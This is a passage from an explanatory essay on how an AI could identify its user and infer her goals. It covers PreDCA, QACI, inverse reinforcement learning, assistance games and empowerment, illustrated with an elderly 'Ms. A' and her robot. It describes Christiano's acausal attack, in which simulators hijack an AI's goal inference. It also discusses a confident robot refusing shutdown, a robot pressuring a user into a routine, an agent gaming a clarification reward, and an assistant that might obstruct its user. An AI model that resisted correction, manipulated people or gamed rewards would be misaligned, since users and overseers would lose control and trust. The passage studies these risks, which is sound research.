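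Kosoy subtracts *K*(*U*), the length in bits of the shortest description of the goal, from this measure, which gives the score *g*(*G*|*U*) − *K*(*U*). If the goal in the example takes 6 bits to describe, 4 bits of agency remain. Without the subtraction, everything would count as a superb agent, because even a kitchen table is better than almost any alternative at being exactly that table. With it, the table scores about zero, because fully describing the goal "be exactly this table" takes about as many bits as the table earns.

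The AI can use the same numbers to estimate which goal a program probably has. The probability of a goal is proportional to 2 raised to the power of its score. Suppose a second goal takes 7 bits to describe and only 1 policy in 4,096 serves it as well as the program does. Its *g* is 12 and its score is 5, so it is twice as likely as the first goal. Many programs could produce Ms. A's behavior so far, and the AI picks the one with the highest score. She has to pursue her goals much better than chance, but not perfectly.

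### Agents that could have prevented the AI

PreDCA first looks for precursors. An agent is a precursor if some policy it could have followed would have kept the AI's code from ever running. Ms. A qualifies because she could have sent the robot back unopened. The engineers who wrote its code qualify too, as do their parents and perhaps a dog that could have prevented the code from running by biting an engineer.

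An agent that exists only because of something the AI did can't qualify as a user, so the AI can't raise its score by creating companions who are easy to please. Hibbard could prevent that danger only by freezing his list.

Kosoy noticed a gap in this definition. Suppose one of the AI's hypotheses includes the fact that Ms. A switched the robot on. Imagining that she didn't contradicts the hypothesis, and the calculation returns nothing usable, so the test could miss the most obvious precursor. To repair this, Kosoy applies the test to vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave open what Ms. A did. She still lists possible gaps in the definition among her main concerns.

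Next, the AI sorts the precursors into benign (humans), irrelevant (animals and earlier AIs) and malign (anything else). It rejects any hypothesis that contains a malign precursor, for reasons related to simulations. Kosoy suggests sorting the precursors using their agency scores, their computing power, a rough model of humans from neuroscience and whatever people know about other AIs.

She has no concrete plan for this classifier and says it needs input from outside computer science. The gap matters because the rest of the definition is meant to be exact, but this part depends on an ordinary identification criterion. The classifier would have to settle every dispute about embryos, unresponsive patients and simulated minds. An agency score would not settle them, since a newborn controls very little and would score far below a chess program.

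### The user as the nearest agent

A robot's human precursors include most of its makers' ancestors. Kosoy proposed identifying the user among them as the agent causally closest to the AI.

The AI measures how strongly one agent affects another by treating the first as if it briefly acted at random. It then calculates the mutual information between those actions and the second agent's observations, which is the number of bits the observations reveal about the actions. Suppose the robot displays one of 16 symbols at random. Ms. A reads the symbol and gets 4 bits. A nurse in the next room hears only whether the robot beeped, which it does for half of the symbols, and gets 1 bit. A stranger across town gets none.

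The AI then looks for loops, in which it affects an agent and the agent affects it in return. The AI's influence spreads outward from the moment it starts. For any later time *t*, a second region contains the past events that could have influenced what the AI observes at *t*. An agent that lies in both regions has completed a loop. Ms. A does this within seconds when she answers the robot's greeting, while an engineer who reads the logs the next morning and sends an update takes a day. To a first approximation, the user is the precursor that completes a loop at the smallest *t*.

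Kosoy adjusted this rule because the two halves of the loop differ. Ms. A can see everything on the robot's screen, but the robot can't measure every nerve signal that leaves her brain. In the adjusted version, the designers fix *t* at a value that only the user should meet, and the AI selects the agent whose loop carries the most information.

In a way, this is the most robust form of recognition. The makers don't need a photograph of Ms. A, and a stroke that changes her face doesn't affect who was in the room when the robot started. An impostor who arrives a year later with a recording of her voice doesn't count as the user, because they weren't there at the start.

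The weak point is the start. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes an AI that wakes up in a room with its user, and compares the risk of having a second agent in the room to *The Fly*, a film in which a teleporter merges a scientist with an insect. If Ms. A's daughter unpacks the robot and tries out a few commands, she may permanently become its user. The sorting step would exclude a chatbot on the kitchen tablet, but it wouldn't exclude the daughter, because she is human too.

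### From recognizing the user to helping her

In the 2023 version, the AI goes through every hypothesis about the world, finds the agents in it and identifies the user. It discards hypotheses that contain no user or more than one. It infers the user's goal in each of the rest, then chooses the policy with the best expected result across them. Suppose two hypotheses remain, with weights 0.8 and 0.2, and the AI infers a different goal for Ms. A from each. A policy that scores 0.9 by the first goal and 0.1 by the second has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

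Kosoy doubts that averaging is the best way to combine them. She suggests adding a step in which the possible users bargain with one another, falling back on the averaged plan if they fail to agree. PreDCA originally combined the goals of all the human precursors, which raised the same choice between averaging and something more like a vote.

"Superimitation" means pursuing someone's goals better than that person could. The AI's advantage should come mainly from greater computing power. Kosoy also considered giving it more senses and actions than the user has, but an AI that inherits a goal defined in terms of experiences might arrange to have those experiences itself. For example, if Ms. A wants to enjoy her garden, a robot might give itself the sensations of enjoying a garden, which would not help her.

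The AI takes its goal from the user, Ms. A, as she was before it began to influence her, so it gains nothing by changing her afterward. Because the AI models her as a program, that earlier version of her also determines what she would do in situations she had never faced. However, the goal can go out of date, as it can in Hibbard's frozen design.

### Whether the inferred goal is the right one

The AI can find Ms. A's program without knowing what she wants. It also has to use the agency score to work out her goal, and a critic of PreDCA showed that this could fail because the highest-scoring goal might be "behave exactly like this brain".

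The argument depends on how the AI draws its random policies. Suppose Ms. A's program makes a million yes-or-no choices over her life and takes about 600,000 bits to describe. If every sequence of choices is equally likely, only one random policy in 2^1,000,000 matches hers exactly. The absurd goal of behaving exactly like her brain then has a *g* of 1,000,000 and takes about 600,000 bits to describe, so its score is about 400,000. Suppose a sensible goal takes 1,000 bits to describe, and one random policy in 2^300,000 serves it as well as she does. Its score is 299,000, which is lower than the absurd goal's. An AI that adopted the absurd goal would consider everything Ms. A does already perfect and find nothing to help her with.

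*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* answers this with a revised measure that compares the program with policies drawn from a distribution that favors short descriptions. The probability of drawing Ms. A's exact policy is then at least roughly 1 in 2^600,000. That limits the absurd goal's *g* to about 600,000 bits, which the length of the goal's description cancels, so any goal with a clearly positive score beats it. Kosoy interprets the revised measure as the number of bits in a program's description that contribute to its agency.

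The revision removes the extreme case, but it doesn't show that the highest-scoring goal will be what Ms. A wants. A goal that mixes her wishes with her habits and mistakes could still score well. Kosoy suspects that an imperfect agent's goal is somewhat ambiguous, and thinks the AI could resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or by avoiding risks. That seems too lax for a robot that may act on the chosen goal for years, because the same behavior often fits very different goals.

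Readers found other problems, which they raised in the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*:

- A short program can be an extremely capable agent if it searches for the best action and runs for an enormous time. It would get a low score because there are so few bits in its description. Kosoy agreed and called the current measure a toy model, since a realistic one would have to count computing time.
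- She had conjectured that two goals with the same ideal policy must be essentially the same. A reader asked whether someone could alter a goal in situations that the policy never reaches. Kosoy replied that this made the conjecture "obviously false" as stated, and suggested ways to repair it.

A more basic objection is that people don't have consistent goals at all. Kosoy responds by comparing a person's goals to the sun's center of mass, which astronomers can use even though nobody can specify which particles belong to the sun. She adds that anyone who asks whether an AI is safe or good already assumes that people have values for it to satisfy. The sun comparison works for questions with a wide margin of error, but it helps less when an AI searches for the best possible outcome, because small errors in the goal can then determine which outcome it chooses.

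In 2025, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argued that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and David Abel and colleagues argued that any measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference the observer chooses. Kosoy's measure does depend on such a choice, because the length of a description varies with the programming language. In her theory, changing the language shifts a program's score by at most a fixed amount. She accepts that there is no standard way to assign a goal to a rock, but expects the choice of language to matter less the stronger the agent is.

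The criticism is a bigger problem for inferring goals than for detecting agents. Suppose changing the language can shift any score by up to 1,000 bits. If Ms. A scores 200,000 bits and her kettle scores 5, she is the agent in either language. But if "she wants company" scores 150,300 and "she wants quiet" scores 150,000, the change could reverse their order.

A mistake here would be hard to correct. Once the AI is confident that it has found its user and her goal, it defers to her only as much as that goal requires. If it has the goal wrong, the robot treats Ms. A's protests as events to plan around. Kosoy lists this among the weaknesses of PreDCA, although she isn't sure that corrigibility, the willingness of an AI to accept correction, is a clear enough concept to build on. She hopes tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would help. She would also combine the method with what she calls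 the Hippocratic principle, which is meant to keep the AI from causing catastrophes out of ignorance.

### Pointing at a record of a person

Other researchers have tried to avoid a general theory of agents by using a record of one particular person. In a version the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2012, engineers record what someone perceives and does over some period, and define the person as the simplest model that fits that record. They then place the modeled person in an imaginary setting with plenty of time and an extremely powerful computer. The AI's goal is whatever the modeled person decides on after thinking it over.

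For Ms. A, the makers would need only a long, detailed recording and a mathematical definition of simplicity. They wouldn't have to say what a person is or scan her brain.

Christiano described two hazards of such definitions in 2011. The first is that the simplest program that reproduces a recording of Ms. A may not be a model of her. Describing a brain takes a great many bits. The laws of physics, an initial state of the universe and directions to where the recording is stored might together take far fewer. Suppose a model of her brain takes 10 million bits and the universe with directions takes 100,000. Each additional bit halves a program's weight, so the program that models the universe gets overwhelmingly more weight. But that program models everything that affects the recording, including the camera, the cable and anyone who edits the file. If the AI uses it to predict what Ms. A would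 do with a new input, the program may instead predict what would end up in the file.

The second hazard is that a powerful civilization in another possible universe could guess that an AI will rely on this definition. The civilization simulates Ms. A's surroundings and stores the result somewhere easy to describe, so that a program describing its universe, with directions to the result, is even shorter than the one for ours. The simulation matches the real recording until the AI needs an answer about her wishes, and then the simulators insert their own answer.

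*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls this kind of threat Christiano's acausal attack, because the attackers have no physical contact with the AI. They don't need to exist in our universe, as long as the AI believes that it may be in theirs. Nobody has observed such an attack, and the case for it rests entirely on reasoning about how an ideal predictor would behave. However, these definitions call for a predictor close to that ideal.

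### Detecting a simulator

Kosoy designed PreDCA with these attacks in mind. It largely avoids the first hazard because the AI is supposed to describe the whole universe. The AI finds Ms. A within that description by her agency and causal position, so it doesn't confuse her with the file.

PreDCA uses the precursor test to guard against simulators. Anyone who runs a simulation containing the AI could have chosen not to start it, and is therefore a precursor. If the simulators are not humans, animals or earlier AIs, the classifier marks them as malign and the AI discards the hypothesis. Looking for the nearest agent would not be enough, since a clever simulator might arrange to be that agent. The defense still depends on the classifier, and simulators who resemble humans closely enough could pass as benign.

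Kosoy later relied more on a second defense, which doesn't need the malign category. She conjectures that two agents who reason in her framework will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar assumptions and share most of their evidence. A simulation that can fool the robot for long has to include Ms. A, because the robot watches her closely. Ms. A then has as much reason as the robot to think she is in a simulation. The robot therefore can't be led to a strange belief that she would reject, and every hypothesis it takes seriously still contains her as the user.

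If someone proves this conjecture, an attacker will have far fewer options, but several questions are still open. The simulators might need only a crude copy of Ms. A that she wouldn't recognize as herself, in which case Kosoy would have the detector accept crude copies too. Kosoy's argument also assumes that Ms. A reasons roughly as the framework describes, which Kosoy considers unclear. Another researcher asked whether something harmful could arise in the procedure that updates the AI's hypotheses, where checks on the hypotheses would miss it. Kosoy answered that the AI must use an algorithm that provably converges on the right hypothesis, but nobody has yet found one for this purpose.

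### Asking what an answer would have been

Tamsin Leake took inspiration from PreDCA but doubted that its mathematics would capture the part of a person's mind that matters. Leake's alternative, QACI (question-answer counterfactual intervals), identifies a piece of data instead of a person.

The user sits at a computer and receives a large random file, called the question. After a day of thinking, the user sends back a file with an answer. The AI does nothing until the answer arrives. Its goal then depends on what the user would have answered to a different question. For example, the imaginary question could be a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. If a day isn't long enough, the imaginary user can write down their progress, and that file becomes the question for another imaginary day.

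Leake and Persson turned this plan into formulas. The hardest part is defining where the file is in a universe made of particles, and what it would mean to replace it. They use pairs of programs. The first splits a complete state of the world into the file and everything else, and the second puts the world back together with any other file of the same length. Many pairs can do this, some in bizarre ways, so the formula gives more weight to pairs that are simple and run quickly. It also favors pairs that change the file without changing much of the world's past.

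A long random file is very unlikely to appear twice by accident, but an attacker could copy it. Leake and Persson's formula has two main protections. It selects the matching world that is closest in time, which is meant to exclude later copies, and it counts an answer only if the file carries a signature computed from the answer and the question. Two more large files of observations, one from before the question and one from after it, help identify which world the AI is in.

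QACI doesn't require a measure of agency or a theory of what humans are. Its drawback is that it defines the user as whoever wrote the answer. If Ms. A falls asleep and her nephew types the reply, the formulas will identify the nephew as the user. Ms. A would also struggle with the task, because the last file in the chain has to contain formal mathematics that the AI can evaluate directly. Leake suggests sending the questions to several people who can work on alignment together.

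The AI still has to predict what someone would write on a day that never happened, possibly over a long chain of such days. A small error in one answer changes the next question. Instead of inferring what the user wants, the AI predicts what the user would say about it, which is easier to define but not obviously easier to get right. A critic added that the AI might have to be superintelligent before it could follow the formulas, in which case its makers could not test the method on a weaker system first.

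### The state of Kosoy's program

PreDCA has made some progress since 2022, mostly in its underlying theory. The original framework contained a condition called monotonicity, under which an agent could never object to the universe running more computations. Kosoy illustrated it with an agent that cares only about being in a red room or a green room. The framework required "neither" to be the worst outcome and "both" to be the best, however much the agent hated green, so no world could be worse than an empty one. An AI with such values couldn't represent Ms. A's opinion that a year of agony would be worse than no year at all, and Kosoy regarded this as the strongest objection to the framework.

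In April 2025, Ogren published a fix to the method for working out which programs a universe runs. The old method always left open the possibility that extra programs were running, or even that every program was. The new method starts from the possibilities with as few running programs as the hypothesis allows. It keeps every feature PreDCA needs and lets an agent dislike some computations.

The rest of the plan is long. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls for a general theory of agents, then a toy model of superimitation with unrealistic assumptions, then a more realistic model, and only then an implementation. In 2023, the proposal was still at the informal stage, and Kosoy told Petillo that she expected AI to need several more decades to become an existential threat. That estimate now looks far too long.

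Few people are working on it. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* is Kosoy's request for money to hire a third researcher for her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. The other member is Alexander Appel, who developed infra-Bayesian physicalism with her. The group had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, and the request raised nothing. The group works mainly on the general theory, and the request lists superimitation as one possible application.

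Kosoy still hopes that someone will eventually build a superintelligence on this basis, but she wants the theory to be much more developed first, and she wants researchers to check its assumptions against other sciences and in scaled-down models. She supports a global moratorium on such systems that would bind her own group too. Without a moratorium, she doesn't commit to waiting for a global academic consensus, which she expects never to come. Her group would still complete these checks first, and would go ahead only if other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause.

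## Inferring what people want from what they do

Kosoy's AI would have to infer a person's goal from the program behind her behavior. Machine-learning researchers have worked since 2000 on a more practical version of this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward function, which scores what happens at each step, and looks for behavior that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behavior and looks for the reward function that explains it.

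The method works well for narrow skills. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about this research, describes a project in which a skilled pilot flew a helicopter and an AI used the recordings to work out how to fly it. It doesn't matter if the inferred reward function differs from what the pilot cared about, as long as the helicopter flies well. Ms. A's robot has a harder task because it will use the goal it infers to make plans she has never demonstrated.

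### A noisily rational person

To get from actions to goals, the robot needs a model of how people choose. If it assumed that Ms. A always picks her best option, it couldn't make sense of a single slip. The standard model treats her as noisily rational, which means that she picks better options more often but not always:

P(option) = exp(β × value of option) ÷ Σ exp(β × value)

The sum covers all her options, and β measures how reliably she picks the better ones. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best one.

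If tea is worth 2 to Ms. A, coffee is worth 1 and β is 1, she picks tea with probability e² ÷ (e² + e¹), or about 73%. If β is 3, the probability rises to 95%. The robot uses the formula in reverse. If she takes tea on 73 mornings out of 100, β times the difference in value must be about 1. The difference could be 1 with a β of 1, or 0.5 with a β of 2. This ambiguity is harmless because she prefers tea either way.

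The formula gives the same 73% if β is −1 and coffee is the drink worth 2. In that case, Ms. A usually chooses the drink she likes less. The robot rules out this possibility only because its makers assumed that β is positive.

The model also treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. Perhaps Ms. A refuses her hearing aid every morning because she forgets how much it helped the day before. After a few hundred refusals, a robot with this model would be almost certain that she prefers not to hear. Researchers have added some biases to the model, such as a tendency to overvalue the present, but they can only add biases they know about.

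### Why behavior can't separate goals from errors

Ideally, the robot would learn Ms. A's errors along with her goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that it can't do this from behavior alone. The paper describes a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behavior and contains all the person's skills, biases and lapses. It assumes that the robot already knows what Ms. A would do in every situation, so the robot only has to find a planner and reward function for which *p*(*R*) is her behavior.

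The trouble is that far too many pairs fit. For any reward function at all, some planner turns it into exactly what Ms. A does. Three of the strangest pairs are also among the simplest:

- A perfect planner has a goal that awards a point for each thing Ms. A actually does. On this account she never makes a mistake.
- A perversely bad planner always picks the worst option, and its goal deducts a point for each thing she does. On this account she gets everything wrong.
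- A planner that ignores goals has a goal that is zero everywhere. On this account she wants nothing and acts by reflex.

Her daughter would give a more sensible account, in which Ms. A wants to stay in her own home, usually acts reasonably and forgets things. But the same actions fit equally well with an account in which she hates living at home. This account replaces *R* with −*R* and the planner with one that pursues the reverse of whatever goal it receives, so the two changes cancel. More observation can't show which account is right, because the robot already knows everything she would do.

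When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and argue that this preference makes the problem worse. Any account that fits must generate Ms. A's behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behavior. Each of the three strange accounts is that program plus a line or two, so it is nearly as short as any account that fits can be. The first is essentially the absurd goal that a critic found in PreDCA, "behave exactly like this brain".

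A sensible account of what people want has to be longer because it also records which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of those people would have to specify how strong this bias was and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The claim about length is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that cultures disagree about what counts as rational, that individuals change their minds about it, and that people haven't found a simple rule for it in thousands of years of thought. The claim also depends on the choice of programming language, as Kosoy's agency score does. The opposite account is a problem even if the conjecture is false, because reversing a goal and a planner takes only a couple of minus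 signs. A preference for simplicity therefore gives little reason to choose Ms. A's goal over its negative.

### Unlimited data

Christiano describes an "easy goal inference problem" in which an AI has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The AI has to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

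His reason is that more data only improves the AI's predictions, and predicting Ms. A perfectly would only let a robot imitate her. A robot that imitated her perfectly would refuse the hearing aid too. To do better than she does, it has to identify which of her actions to treat as mistakes, so Christiano calls the model of her errors "the main affair". People usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but two models can predict her actions equally well and classify different ones as mistakes.

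He doubts that brain science will supply the answer. The human brain, on the most principled account, probably optimizes reproductive success, which nobody wants a robot to pursue for them. He accepts that simple models of error are good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but not for designing a city or running a company. Ms. A's robot falls in between. With a simple model, it could probably learn how she likes her tea, but not whether she should move to a care home.

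### Small errors in the model of a person

An approximate model of Ms. A's errors would be enough if small mistakes in it led to only small mistakes about her goal. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how inaccurate the standard models can be before the inferred goal goes wrong. The model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error. With the noisily rational model, the inferred goal still recommends the right actions as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. But if the goal also has to rank imperfect plans correctly, the only error this model tolerates is a wrong value of β.

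The inferred goal also depends on two other settings, how much a person discounts the future and how actions affect the world. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that an arbitrarily small error in either setting can leave the inferred goal about 0.5 away from the true one. On their scale, two goals are 0 apart when they rank all plans the same way and 1 apart when they rank them in opposite order, and a distance of 0.5 is typical of unrelated goals. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that nearly correct settings would lead to a nearly correct goal.

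For example, suppose Ms. A can walk straight to the sitting room or go through the garden, which scores −1 point because she mildly dislikes it. She values a point one step later at 90% of a point now, but the robot assumes 89%. It might infer a goal that deducts another 890 points for entering the garden and awards 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 89%, those 1,000 points are worth 890 now, so the extra amounts cancel, the detour still scores −1, and the goal fits her behavior exactly. At 90% they are worth 900, and the detour scores −1 − 890 + 900 = 9. If the engineers later corrected the rate, the robot would start steering her through the garden. Leaving the rate alone isn't safe in general either, since the theorem holds whichever rate the robot uses.

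Skalse and Abate use a slippery floor to illustrate errors about the world. A person who tries to step right is equally likely to move straight right or along either of the two diagonals to the right. One goal might give 1 point for any of these moves. Another might deduct 1 point for the straight move and give 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. With the signs reversed for moves to the left, both goals produce the same behavior on this floor. On a dry floor, where every step is straight, a person with the first goal would step right and a person with the second would step left.

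These are worst cases. A robot with common sense would not infer an 890-point penalty for entering a garden, and Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such goals in advance could avoid some of the problem. The designers would then have to be sure that they hadn't excluded the true goal. It is also hard to choose precise settings for the model, because published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely. The theorems show that a robot with a nearly correct model of Ms. A can still misjudge what she wants, though not that it usually would.

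*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents this kind of analysis as a way to learn how much error researchers must remove before they can trust the inferences. It also cites work on a more ordinary mistake, being wrong about the options a person had. If Ms. A never uses the stairlift because nobody told her it works, a robot that assumes she knows will conclude that she likes climbing stairs.

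### What extra assumptions and evidence can do

People infer each other's goals every day and often agree about them. The impossibility result applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They hope that a few modest assumptions of this kind would let a machine learn the rest from data. One proposal they cite starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit how a person behaves. This should let a machine infer that Ms. A is forgetful without giving much weight to the possibility that she is perverse.

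Other kinds of evidence also help, because opposite goals can lead to the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely hand could beat her, but Bob is betting as if he has it. Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think his confidence means he has the better hand.

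Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head would see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner, but only if they knew what the symbols in her head refer to. Working that out is close to the pointers problem. Her friends could instead watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, although they would still need normative assumptions to interpret it. Skalse and Abate likewise suggest combining observed behavior with other sources of data. Ms. A's robot could ask her about the hearing aid, but her answer is also behavior, so it helps only if the robot assumes that she is fairly honest and knows herself fairly well.

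These assumptions are reasonable, and they rule out the idea that Ms. A secretly hates everything she pursues. They help less with ordinary disagreements. For example, she may refuse the hearing aid because she forgets its benefits or because she enjoys the quiet, and people who know her well could disagree about which.

### Keeping the machine uncertain

Another response is to let the machine remain unsure and have it learn while it helps. Alan Fern and colleagues described this arrangement in 2014, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues developed it in 2016. It is now known as an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Both try to maximize the same expected total:

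J = E[Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ)]

Here *s_t* is the state of the world at step *t*, *a_t^H* and *a_t^R* are the actions of the human and the robot, and γ is the discount rate. The robot can't see the goal, θ. It starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as the human acts.

A robot that is uncertain about what someone wants has a reason to accept correction. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that moving Ms. A's bed downstairs would be worth 10 points to her and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10. If it moves the bed without asking, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it announces the plan first and she stops it whenever it is bad, the expected value is 6. If she makes the wrong call a fraction *e* of the time, this falls to 6 − 10*e*, so announcing the plan is still better if she is wrong less than 40% of the time.

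This reason to wait gets weaker as the robot becomes more certain. At 99% confidence, going ahead is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10*e*, so waiting is better only if Ms. A is wrong less than 1% of the time. Yudkowsky's institute based an objection on this, which Astral Codex Ten explains. The machine could refuse to be switched off, keep studying people until it has nothing more to learn, and then pursue the goal it has inferred. If its method of learning is slightly wrong, it ends up like a PreDCA agent that is confident of the wrong goal.

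Russell replied that the machine starts with weak assumptions, converges gradually, and would let people switch it off. He also argued that a method for learning goals is progress over writing them down, just as an algorithm for finding square roots is progress over guessing them. Yudkowsky agreed that it was progress, but not progress on making a machine that people can switch off. Skalse and Abate's results favor Yudkowsky, because they show how a slightly wrong model of human choice could make a machine confident in the wrong goal. Uncertainty protects Ms. A only while the robot gives her true goal a meaningful probability.

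*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that a robot can be unsure which utility function a person has without considering that the person may not have one. If Ms. A's independence and her safety can't be measured on a common scale, the robot is trying to estimate something that doesn't exist.

A robot that is uncertain about Ms. A's goal may also have a reason to change her behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a machine that can override a person's behavior. If the robot leaves Ms. A alone, she gets 50 points by her real goal. If it pressures her into a rigid routine, she gets 45. But the robot assigns a 1% probability to the theory that anyone who follows such a routine must want it, which would make the routine worth 1,000. The expected value of pressuring her is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 45 = 54.55, so the robot does it. Even a very unlikely theory about her goal can determine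 what the robot does if the robot can easily satisfy it.

### An assistant that builds houses

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person and an AI assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, but only the person sees the blueprint. Their shared score goes up a point for each correct block and down a point for each incorrect one.

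A standard learning algorithm produced assistants that built only 0% to 7% of the house. Most blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong, so the assistants learned to do very little. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan.

The assistant also needed simulated people to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared several ways to imitate them:

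| Model of the human player | Prediction error (lower is better) | House finished after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | 12.2 | 79% | 100% |
| Planner based on AlphaZero | 6.9 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation of recorded players | 1.9 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 2.0 | 26% | 91% |
| Real players | – | 25% | 95% |

The noisily rational model, the standard choice in inverse reinforcement learning, was the worst predictor of real players and built far too fast. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. The combination built most like people, so the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

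In simulation, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the human model's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built only about 3%. Real participants then built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each AI assistant and with the human expert, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When AssistanceZero built the walls too high and a player removed one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

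This is good evidence that a machine can infer a complicated goal while it helps. But the researchers gave every player a blueprint, so they knew exactly what each player was trying to build and could train the network on the right answers, while nobody has a blueprint of what Ms. A wants. In some versions of the standard algorithm, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to keep the person from building so that it can place the blocks.

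### Assistance games in conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with messages as the actions and a hidden task as the goal. An early example is *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which sets up an assistance game where the user's goal is a description in ordinary language and the assistant can ask questions. For realism, the assistant's model of the user deliberately differs from the simulated user it talks to.

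*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports early experiments that rewarded an agent for how much its questions revealed about a simulated user's hidden goal. The simulated user was unrealistically cooperative and answered any vague question with the next piece of the goal. The agent soon learned to keep asking whether the user wanted to add anything else. This earned high rewards in training but failed in harder tasks that required precise questions. The researchers fixed the problem by training with a stricter simulated user.

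In theoretical work, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods by which a person and an assistant who meet repeatedly can each learn to play their part almost optimally, though real people may not follow them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that what the robot learns from an action depends on the person's whole way of behaving. If Ms. A knows that the robot is watching, she may put her cup on the top shelf once to show it where cups go. A robot that takes this for ordinary behavior will wrongly conclude that she likes reaching up.

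### Who the machine takes to be the human

All of these methods start with the human already identified. The formula for the assistance game labels the human's actions with an *H*, and Minecraft records which player placed each block. Ms. A's kitchen has no such labels, so her robot needs an identification criterion before it can learn anything about her preferences.

A robot that attributes actions to the wrong person can infer the wrong goal without anyone noticing. For example, Ms. A might choose tea 88% of the time and her daughter coffee 88% of the time, with both using the kitchen equally often. A robot that attributes every cup to Ms. A would see an even split and infer that she doesn't care which she drinks. In fact both women have a strong preference, and more data would only make the robot more confident in its mistake.

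Uncertainty about the goal doesn't protect against this, because the robot is uncertain only about what the human wants, not about who the human is. Designers could make it consider both, but it would then need a way to tell who it was dealing with. If it identified Ms. A by her habits and a stroke changed her tastes, it could mistake her for a visitor when she refused what used to be her favorite food.

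The same gap makes manipulation possible, as it does in QACI. A nephew could teach the robot a new goal without breaking into anything, by pressing the buttons on Ms. A's remote control for a week.

Even with only Ms. A in the house, the designers must answer Kosoy's question of which movements or signals count as hers. If a tremor in her hand makes her turn the television up at three in the morning, the robot could count the tremor as part of her choice and infer that she likes the noise. If it instead counts the tremor as part of the world, like a slippery floor, it needs an accurate model of the tremor, and Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny error in such a model can invalidate the guarantee.

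## Keeping people's options open without predicting what they want

A robot could also help Ms. A without trying to learn her goals. It would find her and then expand what she is able to do. If a bookcase fell across her hall, the robot would move it whether she was heading to the kitchen or the bathroom. This approach comes closest to using recognition alone, because its rule is about what she can do rather than what she prefers.

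### Empowerment

The usual measure of what someone can bring about is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. It is the maximum amount of information that a person's actions can carry about later states of the world:

E(s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

*s* is the current state, *A* is the person's next action or series of actions, and *S*′ is the state that follows. *H* measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the later state before seeing what the person does, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The maximum is taken over every way the person could choose among her actions, including at random.

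Suppose Ms. A can reach four positions in a room, each by a different action that always works. If she chooses at random, an observer starts with log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will end up. Seeing her action removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If someone closes a door and leaves her only two positions, her empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A robot that maximizes her empowerment therefore has a reason to open the door.

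Actions add less to her empowerment when their results are unreliable. If she ends up in the wrong position, out of the two, a tenth of the time, her empowerment is about 0.53 bits. If a robot wheels her to a random position no matter what she does, her empowerment is zero, even though she might end up anywhere.

### Experiments with unknown goals

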